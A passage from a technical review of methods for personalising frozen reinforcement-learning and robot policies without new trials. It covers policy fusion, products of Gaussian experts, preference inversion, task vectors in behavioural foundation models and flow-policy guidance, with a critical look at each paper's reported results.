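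Changing the temperature made no real difference when the user wanted to avoid a region. Both kinds of fusion reached the target every time and almost never entered the region, since an agent has no reason to circle a place it is avoiding. When the user wanted to visit one region and avoid another, dynamic fusion always reached the target and never entered the unwanted region, but it averaged only 0.27 steps in the wanted one, so it must have missed that region in at least 73 per cent of episodes. Fixed fusion averaged 1.12 steps in the wanted region but reached the target only 89 per cent of the time, a trade-off some users might prefer.

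On the highway, dynamic fusion cut the time in an unwanted lane from 10.6 steps to 0.2, and its task score was 38.8, compared with 39.6 for the original agent. When the passenger liked the third lane and disliked the first, the fused agent spent 25.2 steps in the third and 0.3 in the first. Palattuparambil and colleagues report no fixed-temperature results for the highway or Pong, so those experiments support fusion in general but not the temperature rule.

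The text gives η = 0 for every experiment, but the main highway results match the η = 2 rows in the paper's sensitivity table. A higher threshold keeps the preference strong for longer. By the formula, T_pref would start at 0.6 with η = 2 instead of 2.5 with η = 0, which gives the preference about four times as much weight at the beginning of a drive. If the η = 2 label is right, η = 0 would produce somewhat less time in the third lane than the 29.9 steps reported.

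The agent trained on mixed rewards could also have been tuned better. In an appendix experiment, raising its reward weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increased its time in the third lane from 11.6 to 23.7 steps, with a task score of 38.4. Dynamic fusion still did better, but by far less than in the main comparison. The paper's formula applies this weight to the task reward, but raising it moved the results towards the passenger's preference, so either the formula or the results are probably mislabelled.

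In Pong, a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a game that reaches the time limit 0.5. The fused agent's score of 0.48 shows that fusion avoided the constant losses of the other two personalised agents. It doesn't show that the agent could win while keeping its paddle where the user wanted, because an agent that always reached the time limit would score 0.5 without winning a game.

Palattuparambil and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the fused policy can diverge from the task policy. The limit is useful mainly when the preference values are close to the task values, so it gives little assurance to a user who wants something different from the task.

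### When actions are continuous

A highway agent picks from five actions, but a robot's joint or a car's accelerator can take any value in a range. Policies for such machines often describe each control by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The product of two Gaussians is again a Gaussian once rescaled, which makes the combination easy to calculate. Hossain and colleagues use it for their simulated robots:

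1/σ² = α/σ_f² + (1 − α)/σ_p²

μ = σ² · [α μ_f/σ_f² + (1 − α) μ_p/σ_p²].

Here f marks the frozen policy and p the preference policy. The new mean is the average of the two policies' means, weighted by *precision* (1/σ²), so the policy with the narrower bell curve has more influence on it.

Suppose a frozen driving policy has a mean acceleration of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its precision is 100. The preference policy has a mean of 1, and α is 0.5. If the preference policy's standard deviation is 1, its precision is 1 and the new mean is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the car hardly changes its behaviour. If its standard deviation is 0.1, the same as the frozen policy's, the new mean is 0.5, and if it is 0.05, the new mean is 0.8. A plain average of the two means would give 0.5 in all three cases.

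This protects well against a preference model that has learned little, because its bell curve is wide, but not against one that is confidently wrong. If a few mislabelled drives led the model to predict confidently that a passenger loves hard acceleration, the car's acceleration would shift most of the way to the mistaken value.

The setting α is also easy to misread, because the new mean depends on the policies' precisions as well as on α. If the preference policy's standard deviation is a tenth of the frozen policy's, its precision is 100 times as high. Even with α = 0.9, which seems to give the frozen policy 90 per cent of the influence, the new mean then lies 92 per cent of the way towards the preference policy's mean.

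Hossain and colleagues point out that earlier work treated this product and KL-regularised adaptation as separate methods, although they give the same mean when β = α/(1 − α). On 5,000 recorded states for each robot, the means differed by no more than rounding error. In simulated runs at α = 0.5, the two methods earned identical returns in all twelve combinations of robot and goal. They differ only in variance. The paper says the product's variance is 1 + β times as large, but the objective it states implies a factor of 1/α. The factors are equal at α = 0.5, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the experiments because the robots always used the mean action.

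### When steering helped and when it hurt

The frozen policies in these experiments learned by imitating recorded movements, and a separate network learned a preference policy from the same recordings. The preferences were weights on three parts of the simulator's reward: forward speed, economy of effort and staying upright. The researchers chose three sets of weights, one favouring speed, one balanced and one favouring economy. No person rated or compared anything, so the experiments test the method of combining policies, not the learning of preferences from human feedback.

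The main comparison used 3,900 simulated episodes, 25 for each policy in each combination of robot and goal. There were four improvements, five ties and three losses, but the losses were much larger than the gains. The gains were 55, 55, 110 and 144 points, and the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030.

The split also favours steering, because it uses the best method and setting for each combination, and a developer would have to choose these before seeing any returns. With α fixed at 0.5, steering beat the frozen policy in two of the twelve combinations and lost in the other ten. Its average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen policy, 977 for a plain average of the two policies' settings and 682 for the preference policy alone.

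On average, other steering methods did no better than leaving the policy unchanged. One applied the exponential formula directly, with a learned value function as the score. For a Gaussian policy, this moves the mean along the gradient of the estimated value by an amount proportional to σ²/β. At β = 1, the average return was 438. The learned values were reliable near the recorded actions, but following their gradient moved the robots away from those actions, and the hopping robot fell over early. Two versions with other value functions, one deliberately pessimistic, were much steadier and averaged 1,356 and 1,438.

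Hossain and colleagues regard robustness to a bad preference policy as their main finding. They damaged the preference policy in three ways and compared the average returns:

| Preference policy | Used alone | Plain average | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its parameters | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

The frozen policy averaged 1,411 in the same test. The product did best in every row, and with a random preference policy it did slightly better than the frozen policy alone. That small lead is presumably luck, since a random policy contains no information about the goal and each combination had only nine episodes.

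The noisy case is less reassuring, because steering lost more than half of the frozen policy's return. The paper attributes the method's robustness to the low precision of a damaged preference policy. That explanation fits the random policy, but the noisy one may have kept its narrow bell curves while its means went wrong, like the confidently wrong case in the acceleration example. A preference model fitted to a few inconsistent answers from a real user could resemble either policy, so a developer should check its precision before relying on this protection.

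### The limit set by the frozen policy

Hossain and colleagues then tried five values of α with harder sets of recordings. One set came from policies still in training, and another mixed the movements of middling and expert policies. Steering with the first set usually matched the frozen policy once α reached 0.9, but steering with the second was usually destructive. When a walking robot was steered towards speed, its score dropped from 4,920 points to between 62 and 399 at every value of α, and it often fell early.

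According to the text, steering hurt all nine combinations in the second group at every setting, but the tables show two exceptions, both with the hopping robot. In one, steering towards economy raised the return from 1,469 to 2,562.

These returns also use the simulator's standard reward, whatever the new goal was, so they measure how much of the original skill survived. A robot that has learned to save effort may well score lower without having failed. But the collapses are real failures, because a robot that falls over has failed under any of the three goals.

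The researchers also tested steering on a four-legged robot in a maze, where neither the frozen policy nor any steered version of it ever reached the goal. They conclude that steering is limited by how competent the frozen policy is. If the frozen policy can't do the task, there is no working behaviour to steer, and if it is already close to the best possible, almost any change makes it worse.

The narrow preference policies that α fails to restrain may also be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the combined mean always lies between the two original means. If one policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the value between them points at the obstacle. Similarly, combining two good gaits may make the agent stumble. Discrete actions avoid this problem because the agent always takes an action that one of the policies rates fairly highly.

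### Choosing how far to go

The developer still has to set α, but cannot test several values without new trials. Hossain and colleagues propose a KL budget, which limits the average divergence between the combined and frozen policies. A program calculates this divergence on recorded states for each value of α, then picks the value that steers most strongly within the budget. For the running robot, a budget of 0.1 led to α = 0.8, 0.3 to α = 0.5, and 1.0 to α = 0.05.

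According to the paper, the selector usually lands at or near the best setting, but the evidence for this is thin. The published comparison covers one robot and estimates returns with a learned value function instead of running the simulator. On the speed goal, the estimates range from 5.434 for the frozen policy to 5.464 for the best setting. A budget of 0.1 reached 5.443, which is less than a third of the available gain. For every goal, the best setting was also the strongest steering available, so a looser budget could only help. The comparison therefore did not test the harder problem of recognising when weaker steering would be better.

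The learned value function is also unreliable for judging policies. For the walking robot with the speed goal, its estimate was 13 per cent higher for the equal mix (2.90) than for the frozen policy (2.56). In the simulator, however, even the best steered policy lost 2,030 points with this robot and goal.

The divergence itself looks more informative. At α = 0.5, the three combinations that steering hurt had divergences of 5.0, 15.2 and 29.4, while the four that it helped had divergences between 1.3 and 5.3. A budget slightly below 5 would have ruled out the equal mix in all three harmful cases and in only one of the helpful ones. Twelve combinations examined after the results were known can't establish a threshold, but a developer can calculate the divergence before the agent runs, so it is a sensible warning sign.

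A per-step budget also allows more change than it appears to, because divergences add up over a trajectory. An average of 0.1 per step comes to 5 over a 50-step drive and 100 over 1,000 steps. Hossain and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in return that includes a penalty for departing from the frozen policy. With the usual discounting of future rewards, the penalty's coefficient is 19,800, so the bound is far too loose to be reassuring.

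### When the frozen policy protects the user

Multiplication appears to offer a firm guarantee, because any action with zero probability under the frozen policy also has zero probability in the product, however highly the preference model rates it. This holds for the exponential formula and for the product of experts whenever α is above zero. *Experience as a Compass* presents this property as a source of stability, since the adapted system stays within the support of the original model.

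The guarantee covers only actions with a probability of exactly zero, and most policies give no action zero probability. A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, because an exponential is never zero. Palattuparambil and colleagues chose it partly so that two policies that would otherwise have no action in common still have a usable product. But this also means their requirement to stay within the shared support excludes no actions. A Gaussian likewise gives every acceleration a positive density, including dangerous ones, and a language model normally gives every token some probability.

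A strong preference can then override the frozen policy even when that policy strongly favours another action. Suppose an action's task value is 10 lower than the alternative's and T_task is 0.6. The frozen policy favours the alternative by about 17 million to one. If the preference values favour the first action by 6 and T_pref is at the highway minimum of 0.3, the preference contributes 6/0.3 = 20 and the task only 10/0.6 = 16.7, so the agent takes the first action.

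How often this happens depends on the preference policy. In an offline check, Hossain and colleagues counted how often each method chose an action to which the frozen policy gave a probability below 0.01. Sampling from the frozen policy alone produced such actions 2.4 per cent of the time. Multiplying it by a preference policy learned from the recordings produced them 1.9 per cent of the time, but the figure rose to 15.4 per cent when the preference policy came from a learned value function. An agent that only maximised the learned values chose such actions 99.9 per cent of the time.

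A developer can completely rule out forbidden actions by setting their probability to exactly zero before combining the policies. This works for single actions that a program can recognise, such as changing lane when another car is alongside. It doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a car could change lane constantly, with each change allowed on its own, and end up in traffic situations that the frozen policy rarely met and may handle badly.

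The same property limits what a user can ask for. When Hossain and colleagues gave the running robot the goal of going backwards, their value function assigned every steered policy a slightly lower value than the frozen one. *Lever* (2026) studies a related system that combines a library of fixed policies without new interaction. With only one-step lookahead, the system can only select and combine behaviour over known transitions. Producing a behaviour that the frozen policy almost never produces requires a method that can steer beyond the support.

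## Finding an input that makes the frozen model match a user

In a model with a latent vector, changing the vector changes the model's behaviour. If one value makes a driving model keep to the first lane and another makes it keep to the third, a developer can personalise the car by finding the value that suits the passenger. The developer searches over far fewer numbers than the network has weights, 16 in one of the systems below and a few hundred in another.

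The approach works only if the developer pretrained the model with a latent input that affects something the user cares about. If the latent input in a driving model controls only speed, no value of it will move the car into the third lane.

### Preference inversion

Ng and colleagues developed preference inversion for diffusion planners. A diffusion planner produces a whole stretch of behaviour at once, as a grid with one column for each time step, containing the state and the action planned for that step. During training, a program takes a recorded trajectory, adds random noise ε at a randomly chosen strength k, and trains a network to predict the noise by reducing the loss

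‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, k)‖²,

where τ_k is the noisy trajectory and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps until a plausible trajectory remains.

The latent vector z is a further input to this network. Nobody labels the recordings during pretraining, so the program computes z from each recording. It hides the stretch that the planner has to reconstruct, passes the rest through a small learned layer, averages the result over time and squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. If the program did not hide that stretch, z could simply give away the answer. With it hidden, z can only convey what the stretch has in common with the rest of the trajectory, such as a gait or a favoured lane. The planner and the small layer, f, train together on the loss

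‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k, f(τ_full), k)‖².

The developer then freezes the planner. A new user has no recording that shows exactly what they want, so the program drops f and searches for the vector directly. It starts with two random vectors, a "winner" z_w and a "loser" z_l, and adjusts them to reduce

‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k^w, z_w, k)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(τ_k^l, z_l, k)‖²,

where τ^w is the trajectory the user preferred in a pair and τ^l is the one they rejected. The name comes from image generation, where inversion means finding the input that makes a fixed model reproduce a given picture.

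To generate behaviour, the program combines three predictions at every denoising step:

ε_user = (1 + u) · ε_θ(x, z_w, k) − u · ε_θ(x, z_l, k)

ε_final = (1 + v) · ε_user − v · ε_θ(x, ∅, k).

Here x is the partly denoised plan, and ∅ means the network receives no vector. The first line moves the plan away from what the user rejected, and the second exaggerates how the user's behaviour differs from the model's ordinary output. Ng and colleagues set u to 0.02, so the loser vector has little influence. For example, if the winner vector gives a prediction of 1.0 and the loser vector gives 0.5, the first line comes to 1.01. Including the loser vector still improved scores by 1 to 3 per cent, and helped most when there were few comparisons.

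Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss never compares the two trajectories in a pair, so matching each winner with a different loser would not change it. The labels only sort the trajectories into winners and losers, and z_w describes what is typical of the winners. When pairs are chosen at random, a mediocre drive wins whenever its opponent is worse, so the average winner is only at about the 67th percentile of the user's taste. The terms in u and v can push the plan beyond that average, but a developer has to choose how far.

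### Tests with computed labels

The main experiments used recordings of three simulated robots: a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each robot had two datasets, one mixing middling and expert behaviour and one containing everything recorded while a policy was still learning. A program labelled pairs of trajectories, always preferring the one with the higher task reward. The researchers pretrained the planner for a million updates, then used 5,000 updates to fit 16-number vectors to 10, 25, 50 or 100 labelled pairs.

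Preference inversion consistently did better than the alternatives, which included fine-tuning all the weights, fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, and guiding the planner with a separately trained reward model. Its lead grew as the number of comparisons fell, and it beat the unadapted planner even with ten. Those three alternatives needed more than 50 comparisons to beat the unadapted planner, and with fewer they often did worse than it. LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning.

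All the methods peaked at around 5,000 updates. With further training, preference inversion's performance dropped slightly and then levelled off, while the fine-tuned models kept getting worse, and did so quickly after 30,000 updates. This stability helps when a developer cannot run the agent to find out when to stop training. Preference inversion adjusts only 16 numbers and leaves the network's weights fixed, which probably limits how much extra training can harm performance.

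These tests provide little evidence about personal taste, because the "preference" was for doing the task well. When Ng and colleagues plotted the latent vectors from the mixed datasets, they found separate clusters of low, medium and high reward. The search therefore only had to find the cluster of expert behaviour, which may explain why vectors of 2 to 32 numbers worked about equally well. Matching two people who want different things from an equally competent robot would be harder.

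### A test with three people

Ng and colleagues recognised this and ran a second experiment with human labels. They first trained policies that all walked well but in different ways, and pretrained a planner on 750 of their episodes. Three people then made 100 comparisons each, and each followed a consistent rule that they also wrote down. One wanted the back leg to swing high with the body leaning forward, another wanted an upright body with the front knee bent, and the third wanted gentle hopping with fairly fast strides.

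Each method then generated 100 trajectories, and the three people picked those closest to their own descriptions. Preference inversion received the vast majority of the votes against the two best alternatives. This is better evidence of personalisation than the six benchmark datasets provide, since every option was a competent walk and the people judged only its style. But the test was small, and ordinary users' labels would be less consistent because they don't write down a rule and stick to it. The votes also don't show how closely preference inversion matched the descriptions, or whether the adapted robot walked as reliably as before.

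### Task vectors

A *behavioural foundation model* defines the latent vector mathematically, whereas in preference inversion the vector's meaning emerges from the recordings. The model learns from recordings without rewards and can then produce a policy for any of a wide range of rewards, each of which corresponds to a task vector z.

The best-known version uses the forward-backward representation, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021. It starts from the successor measure M(s′ | s, a), the amount of time the agent will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The Q-value of an action is this time multiplied by the reward in each state:

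Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) · r(s′).

The model approximates M with two learned vectors, a forward vector F(s, a, z) and a backward vector B(s′):

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how often s′ appears in the recordings. Putting this into the first equation gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, with z = E[r(s) B(s)].

The expectation is an average over recorded states, so a developer can compute a task vector from a reward by multiplying and averaging, without further training. The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

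Suppose B contains two numbers. The first is +1 when the car is in the third lane and −1 elsewhere, and the second is +1 when the car is fast and −1 when it is slow. Suppose also that the recordings are spread evenly over the four combinations. A reward of 1 in the third lane and 0 elsewhere then gives z = (0.5, 0), which selects a policy that heads for the third lane regardless of speed.

That vector leaves out the original task, but a passenger who likes the third lane presumably still wants to reach a destination. Because z is an average of r(s)B(s), adding two rewards adds their task vectors. If the original reward was 1 for driving fast, its vector is (0, 0.5), and the sum (0.5, 0.5) represents both driving fast and using the third lane. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give the preference.

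### From comparisons to a task vector

The obvious way to use a passenger's comparisons is to fit a reward to them and put it into the formula for z. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two tasks with a simulated walker. The agent did much worse than with the true reward because the fitted rewards bunched together in the middle of the range.

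They got better results by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in B. Pretraining keeps those numbers roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale, and under that condition the weights are the task vector itself. They therefore fitted z directly, with the loss

L(z) = −ln σ(z · (b⁺ − b⁻)),

where b⁺ is the average of B over the preferred segment and b⁻ is the average over the rejected one. The paper describes this as doing without a reward model, but it is the Bradley–Terry loss with z · b as the score, so z is a reward model with a few hundred weights. The loss is convex in z, which means the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The method also keeps z at a fixed length, so a user who answers with perfect consistency cannot drive the scores apart without limit.

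Yang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 over four tasks for each simulated body. The last column shows the best of five methods that train a new policy from the comparisons.

| Simulated body | Frozen model, comparisons | Frozen model, true rewards | Fine-tuned model, comparisons | Best new policy |
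|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 386 | 622 | 313 |
| Walker | 533 | 720 | 763 | 254 |
| Four-legged robot | 663 | 562 | 847 | 631 |
| Point in a maze | 69 | 399 | 571 | 338 |

The paper reports the frozen model's cheetah average as 345, but the four task scores average 424. The second column is only roughly comparable with the first because it comes from a separate experiment in which the model saw the true reward for 10,000 states. But for the three robots, fitting a task vector to comparisons produced better policies than training from scratch, without changing any of the model's weights.

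Fine-tuning improved every average, and in the maze the model succeeded only with it. Rewards in the maze are so rare that most pairs would have counted as ties under the rule used for the other bodies. The researchers dropped that rule and forced a choice, so many of the labels probably carried little information. The recordings also cluster around the starting corner. For the goal in the opposite corner, the frozen model scored 12 and the fine-tuned model scored 6.

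Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the policy loses. The bound loosens if the compared segments barely differ in some direction of B. For example, if all the drives a passenger sees have the same following distance, her answers cannot determine how much weight it should have.

Only the fine-tuned version used human labels, which concerned success at a task more than personal taste. The tasks were a simulated hand turning a pen, with 100 comparisons in each of two datasets, and a robot arm pressing a button, with 200. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as the better of two rival methods on the button task (71 against 70), better on one pen dataset (89 against 75) and worse on the other (70 against 76). However, 55 to 60 per cent of the human labels for the pen contradicted the true reward. That is worse than chance, so most of the hand's skill presumably came from the pretraining.

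The other recent studies of task inference described here use rewards that researchers specified. Apparently, no study has yet tested whether a frozen behavioural foundation model can match a real person's preferences.

### When the features leave something out

In theory, the policy for a task vector is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the model's features and pretraining was perfect. But the features come from the recordings, and a user may care about something the features don't capture.

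Suppose a passenger wants a wide gap to the car ahead, and each state gets a reward of +1 for a wide gap and −1 for a narrow one. The two-number B in the earlier example records only lane and speed. If wide gaps are equally common at every speed and in every lane, z is (0, 0), and the model gets no information about the passenger's preference. If three-quarters of the slow states but only a quarter of the fast ones have a wide gap, z is (0, −0.5), and the car would drive slowly whatever the gap. The second failure is worse in practice because a developer might see the car's behaviour change and conclude that the personalisation worked.

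In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) give this problem and poor coverage of the states that earn reward as reasons why the standard calculation produces disappointing policies. They searched for better task vectors by running the agent on 64 simulated tasks with the policy network frozen, and performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes. The frozen models could therefore already perform better than they did with the vectors from the standard calculation. However, the search breaks the rule against new trials, and one version also needs to restart the simulator from arbitrary states, which is impossible with a real car.

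Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, found a way to choose a better vector without new trials. The usual calculation amounts to a least-squares fit, which minimises the total error over all recorded states. Most of those states earn little, so the fit can be badly wrong about the few that matter most. Their correction splits the states into a high-reward set G and a remainder N, then adjusts z to reduce

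ln Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + ln Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λ · E[(φ(s) · z − φ(s) · z_LS)²].

Here φ(s) is the feature vector of state s and z_LS is the least-squares solution. The first term raises the predicted rewards of the good states, especially those with the lowest predictions. The second term lowers the predicted rewards of the other states, especially those with the highest predictions. The last term keeps z from moving too far from z_LS.

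On a benchmark of navigation and manipulation tasks, the correction raised average success from 28.7 to 35.1 per cent over five kinds of learned features, and took less than a second to compute. The two search methods of Sikchi and colleagues reached only 20.8 and 27.7 per cent on the same tasks, worse than leaving the vector unchanged. They had just 20 episodes per task, and these tasks give a reward only at the goal, so most episodes probably gave them nothing to learn from.

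The correction also made the size of the vector matter less. In one maze, increasing the number of features from 50 to 500 cut the least-squares policy's success rate from 74 to 9 per cent, while the corrected policy's fell from 88 to 80 per cent.

The correction depends mainly on which states are better than others, and less on their exact rewards, which is encouraging for personalisation. A passenger could mark the moments she liked in a recording, and those moments could serve as G, though Tu and colleagues did not try this. The correction cannot supply a feature that φ lacks. If nothing in φ reflects the gap between cars, no z can separate wide gaps from narrow ones.

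The standard calculation also needs a reward for every state in a sizeable sample of recordings. A formula can supply these rewards instantly, but without one a person would have to rate thousands of moments. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the agent act. The method keeps a set of task vectors consistent with the rewards received so far and repeatedly follows the most promising one. In simulation, it identified the task in a handful of episodes and eventually matched or beat the standard calculation. It needs far fewer labels but collects them through new trials, so it is an online alternative to the offline methods.

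### Choosing the value from a request in words

If the latent input is a single number with a clear meaning, the user may not need to compare recordings. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz et al., 2026) uses a language model to turn a request such as "wipe more gently" into the number that goes into a robot's policy.

During training, an encoder reads each demonstration and assigns it a style value z, and a policy learns to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the current state and z. A second loss spreads the values out evenly:

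(|z_i − z_j| − β · d(ξ_i, ξ_j))²,

where d is the average distance between two demonstrations at matching moments and β is a learned scale. Two demonstrations that differ twice as much should be twice as far apart on the scale. On its own, this loss would be zero if every demonstration had the same z and β were zero, but the policy could not then tell the styles apart and would imitate them badly.

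When someone uses the robot, the language model replaces the encoder. It receives the lowest and highest values of z, a description of each extreme, the current value and the request, and returns a number. Its instructions also state that the style varies linearly, and that "slightly more" means a move of 10 to 20 per cent of the range and "much more" 30 to 40 per cent. The language model therefore does less reasoning than it first appears to, which helps anyone who wants predictable behaviour.

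Robledo and colleagues tested the system on a simulated arm wiping a table and on a real arm folding a T-shirt with a human partner. The wiping policy learned from 30 demonstrations at five heights, where a lower height meant more pressure, and the folding policy learned from 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. Some of the target styles did not appear in the demonstrations.

The system came closest to the target style on both tasks, although it used descriptions of only the two extremes. Policies that took the words directly as input did about as well when the researchers labelled every style, but much worse when they labelled only the extremes. The spacing loss made little difference to wiping but improved folding substantially. Given the request "a bit more loosely than before" five times in a row, the system made progressively looser folds, while the policies that took words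 directly soon settled on a single style.

There are no results from real users. A second language model, which knew the details of the task, wrote all the requests, and the researchers measured error as the distance between the intended and actual positions of the robot's hand. Real people would probably phrase their requests less helpfully, and might not agree that the resulting pressure was "gentle". The style also has only one dimension, so the system cannot handle requests such as "firmly but slowly".

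Absolute requests meet both conditions of offline personalisation and require even less from the user than comparisons do. A request for more or less of something than before is a borderline case, because the user has to watch the robot act before responding.

### What the pretraining has to provide

These systems work along dimensions that varied in their training data or that the researchers deliberately varied. Robledo and colleagues recorded different wiping heights, and Ng and colleagues trained policies to walk in different styles before asking anyone which they liked. Large movements also count as large differences in style under the distance d in *TacStyle*, so a slight tremor would take up almost none of the scale, even if a user cared about it.

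Variety in the recordings is not sufficient either, because the policy must also practise with useful vectors. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that most behavioural foundation models train on randomly drawn task vectors. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a random direction has almost nothing to do with what the agent's body can do, so nearly every behaviour earns the same reward and the policy learns little. They prove that the average variance in return between policies is

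(1/d) Σ λ_i,

where d is now the number of dimensions and the λ_i measure how much achievable behaviour varies in each direction. If the λ_i add up to 10, the variance is 0.2 with 50 dimensions and 0.02 with 500.

Bendib and colleagues instead drew the training vectors from stretches of recorded behaviour, which improved performance on new tasks by an average of 20 per cent. Preference inversion similarly computes z from recordings during pretraining. Both methods fix the vector's useful range before any user arrives, so the developer has to anticipate roughly what users will want.

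Developers can check part of this offline. Yang and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of the frozen features could reproduce the benchmark rewards on 10,000 recorded states, and the errors were very small. A developer could run the same test on likely preferences, such as lane, following distance and harsh braking, before asking a passenger anything. A large error would show that the features are inadequate, but a small one would not guarantee a good policy, because least squares can fit most states well and still fit the few important ones badly.

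A developer whose frozen model has no latent input would have to train further to add one. Policies that generate actions from random noise don't need this training, because the starting noise is already an input that a program can search over.

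## Steering a robot's action sampling with recorded corrections

Many recent robot policies generate each movement from random noise, so developers can steer them without changing the weights. The policies in this section use *flow matching*, a method closely related to the diffusion used by the planners described above. Most of the experiments use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position, and returns a *chunk*, a short sequence of actions.

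### From noise to a chunk of actions

During training, a program takes a recorded chunk a, draws random noise z of the same size and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t) z + t a, with t between 0 and 1.

A network v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the chunk, given the state s, the mixture and t, by reducing

‖v(s, x_t, t) − (a − z)‖².

To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps of size δ:

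x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · v(s, x_t, t).

Sampling typically takes ten steps. Suppose the recordings show a robot passing an obstacle on the left (−1) and on the right (+1) equally often. At the first step, the noise contains no information about the side, so the network points towards the average, 0. As t increases, the network points increasingly towards one side, and the finished action lands near −1 or +1. A Gaussian policy fitted to the same recordings would have its mean at 0, where the obstacle is.

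A second model can choose the starting noise, add a push at each step, or pick one of several finished chunks.

### Turning takeovers into a preference score

In PreferenceFlow, Tang and colleagues add a push at each step, using a preference model fitted to the plug-insertion takeovers described earlier. A program cuts each takeover into overlapping windows of 10 actions, one starting at every action. For each window, it gives the frozen policy the state at the start of the window, samples a chunk and keeps the first 10 actions. These are paired with the person's 10 actions, which count as preferred. At the robot's rate of 30 actions per second, an unbroken takeover of two to five seconds yields 51 to 141 pairs, so 50 episodes can supply several thousand.

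Nobody compares the two movements, so the label depends on the assumption that a person who took over did better than the policy would have done. The pairing is also slightly uneven, because the person could watch and adjust during the window, while the policy planned all 10 actions from the first observation.

The preference model F(s, a) uses the frozen policy's internal summary of the images, instruction and robot position. It scores each of the 10 actions separately and averages the results. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between the two scores divided by a temperature τ.

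When the researchers let the model examine the 10 actions together, success on the robot dropped from 90.5 to 77 per cent. They suggest that this version may have learned how people generally move. These labels carry that risk because a model could get every comparison right by distinguishing human movements from a machine's, without learning anything about plugs.

### The guided update

The preference model has only seen finished chunks, but guidance has to act on half-finished ones. Tang and colleagues borrow the solution from Q-Guided Flow, which Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, designed for a learned Q-value. At each step, the program estimates the finished chunk by following the current direction all the way to the end:

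â = x_t + (1 − t) · v(s, x_t, t).

It then computes the gradient of the score at â, the direction in which the score rises fastest, and adds it to the frozen policy's direction:

x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · [v(s, x_t, t) + λ ∇F(s, â)].

Suppose that halfway through (t = 0.5) one number in the chunk is 0.2 and v is 0.6. The estimate â is then 0.5. If the gradient there is 0.4, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the number moves to 0.28, compared with 0.26 without the gradient.

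For a well-trained network, â is the average of all the chunks that could have produced the current mixture. In the obstacle example, â starts at 0 regardless of the noise. If the user prefers the left, the score's gradient at 0 pushes the sample left while it could still end up on either side.

Zhou and colleagues found that this rough estimate worked better than more exact calculations, probably because it makes choosing between distinct kinds of action easier. Running the whole sampling process to get the finished chunk gave worse results. Differentiating through that process took a lot of compute, and tiny changes in the noise altered the gradient substantially. Taking the gradient at the noisy chunk itself needed little compute but was misleading, because the value network had never trained on noisy actions.

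The exponential reweighting formula motivates the update, but the update doesn't sample exactly from the reweighted policy, so the strength λ has to be chosen separately.

### Why the slope of the score matters

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores, but guidance depends on the slope between them, which can be much larger when the two actions are close together, as in precise work. Suppose a correction differs from the robot's action by only 0.05, on a scale where v is typically around 1. With τ = 1, the score gap must be about 3 to give the correction a 95 per cent probability of being preferred, so the average slope is about 60. Even with λ at 0.1, the push from guidance would be about six times as large as v.

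Tang and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss. The gradient cap,

[max(0, ‖∇F(s, a)‖ − g_max)]²,

applies to both chunks in each pair and penalises only slopes above g_max. The zero-gradient penalty,

‖∇F(s, a_expert + ε)‖²,

flattens the score around actions from expert demonstrations, where ε is a little random noise. It discourages the model from interfering with movements that are already fine.

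With λ unchanged, removing only the cap cut mean success to 15 per cent, and removing only the zero-gradient penalty cut it to 5 per cent. With both removed, the robot was too unstable to test. The researchers then lowered λ for each version until the robot ran stably. Mean success was then 81 per cent without the cap, 74.5 per cent without the penalty and 69 per cent without either. The frozen policy also achieved 69 per cent, so the plain preference score did not improve success when λ was low enough for the robot to run stably.

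The zero-gradient penalty may suit personal preferences poorly. A user who wants gentler insertions is objecting to the routine movements themselves, but the penalty trains the model to leave those movements unchanged.

### Results on four insertion tasks

Each method had 50 real trials per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Ethernet | USB | SATA | Charger | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
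| Frozen policy | 66 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 69 |
| Q-Guided Flow | 74 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| FlowDAgger | 78 | 80 | 76 | 80 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 82 | 84 | 88 | 84 | 84.5 |
| PreferenceFlow | 90 | 92 | 92 | 88 | 90.5 |

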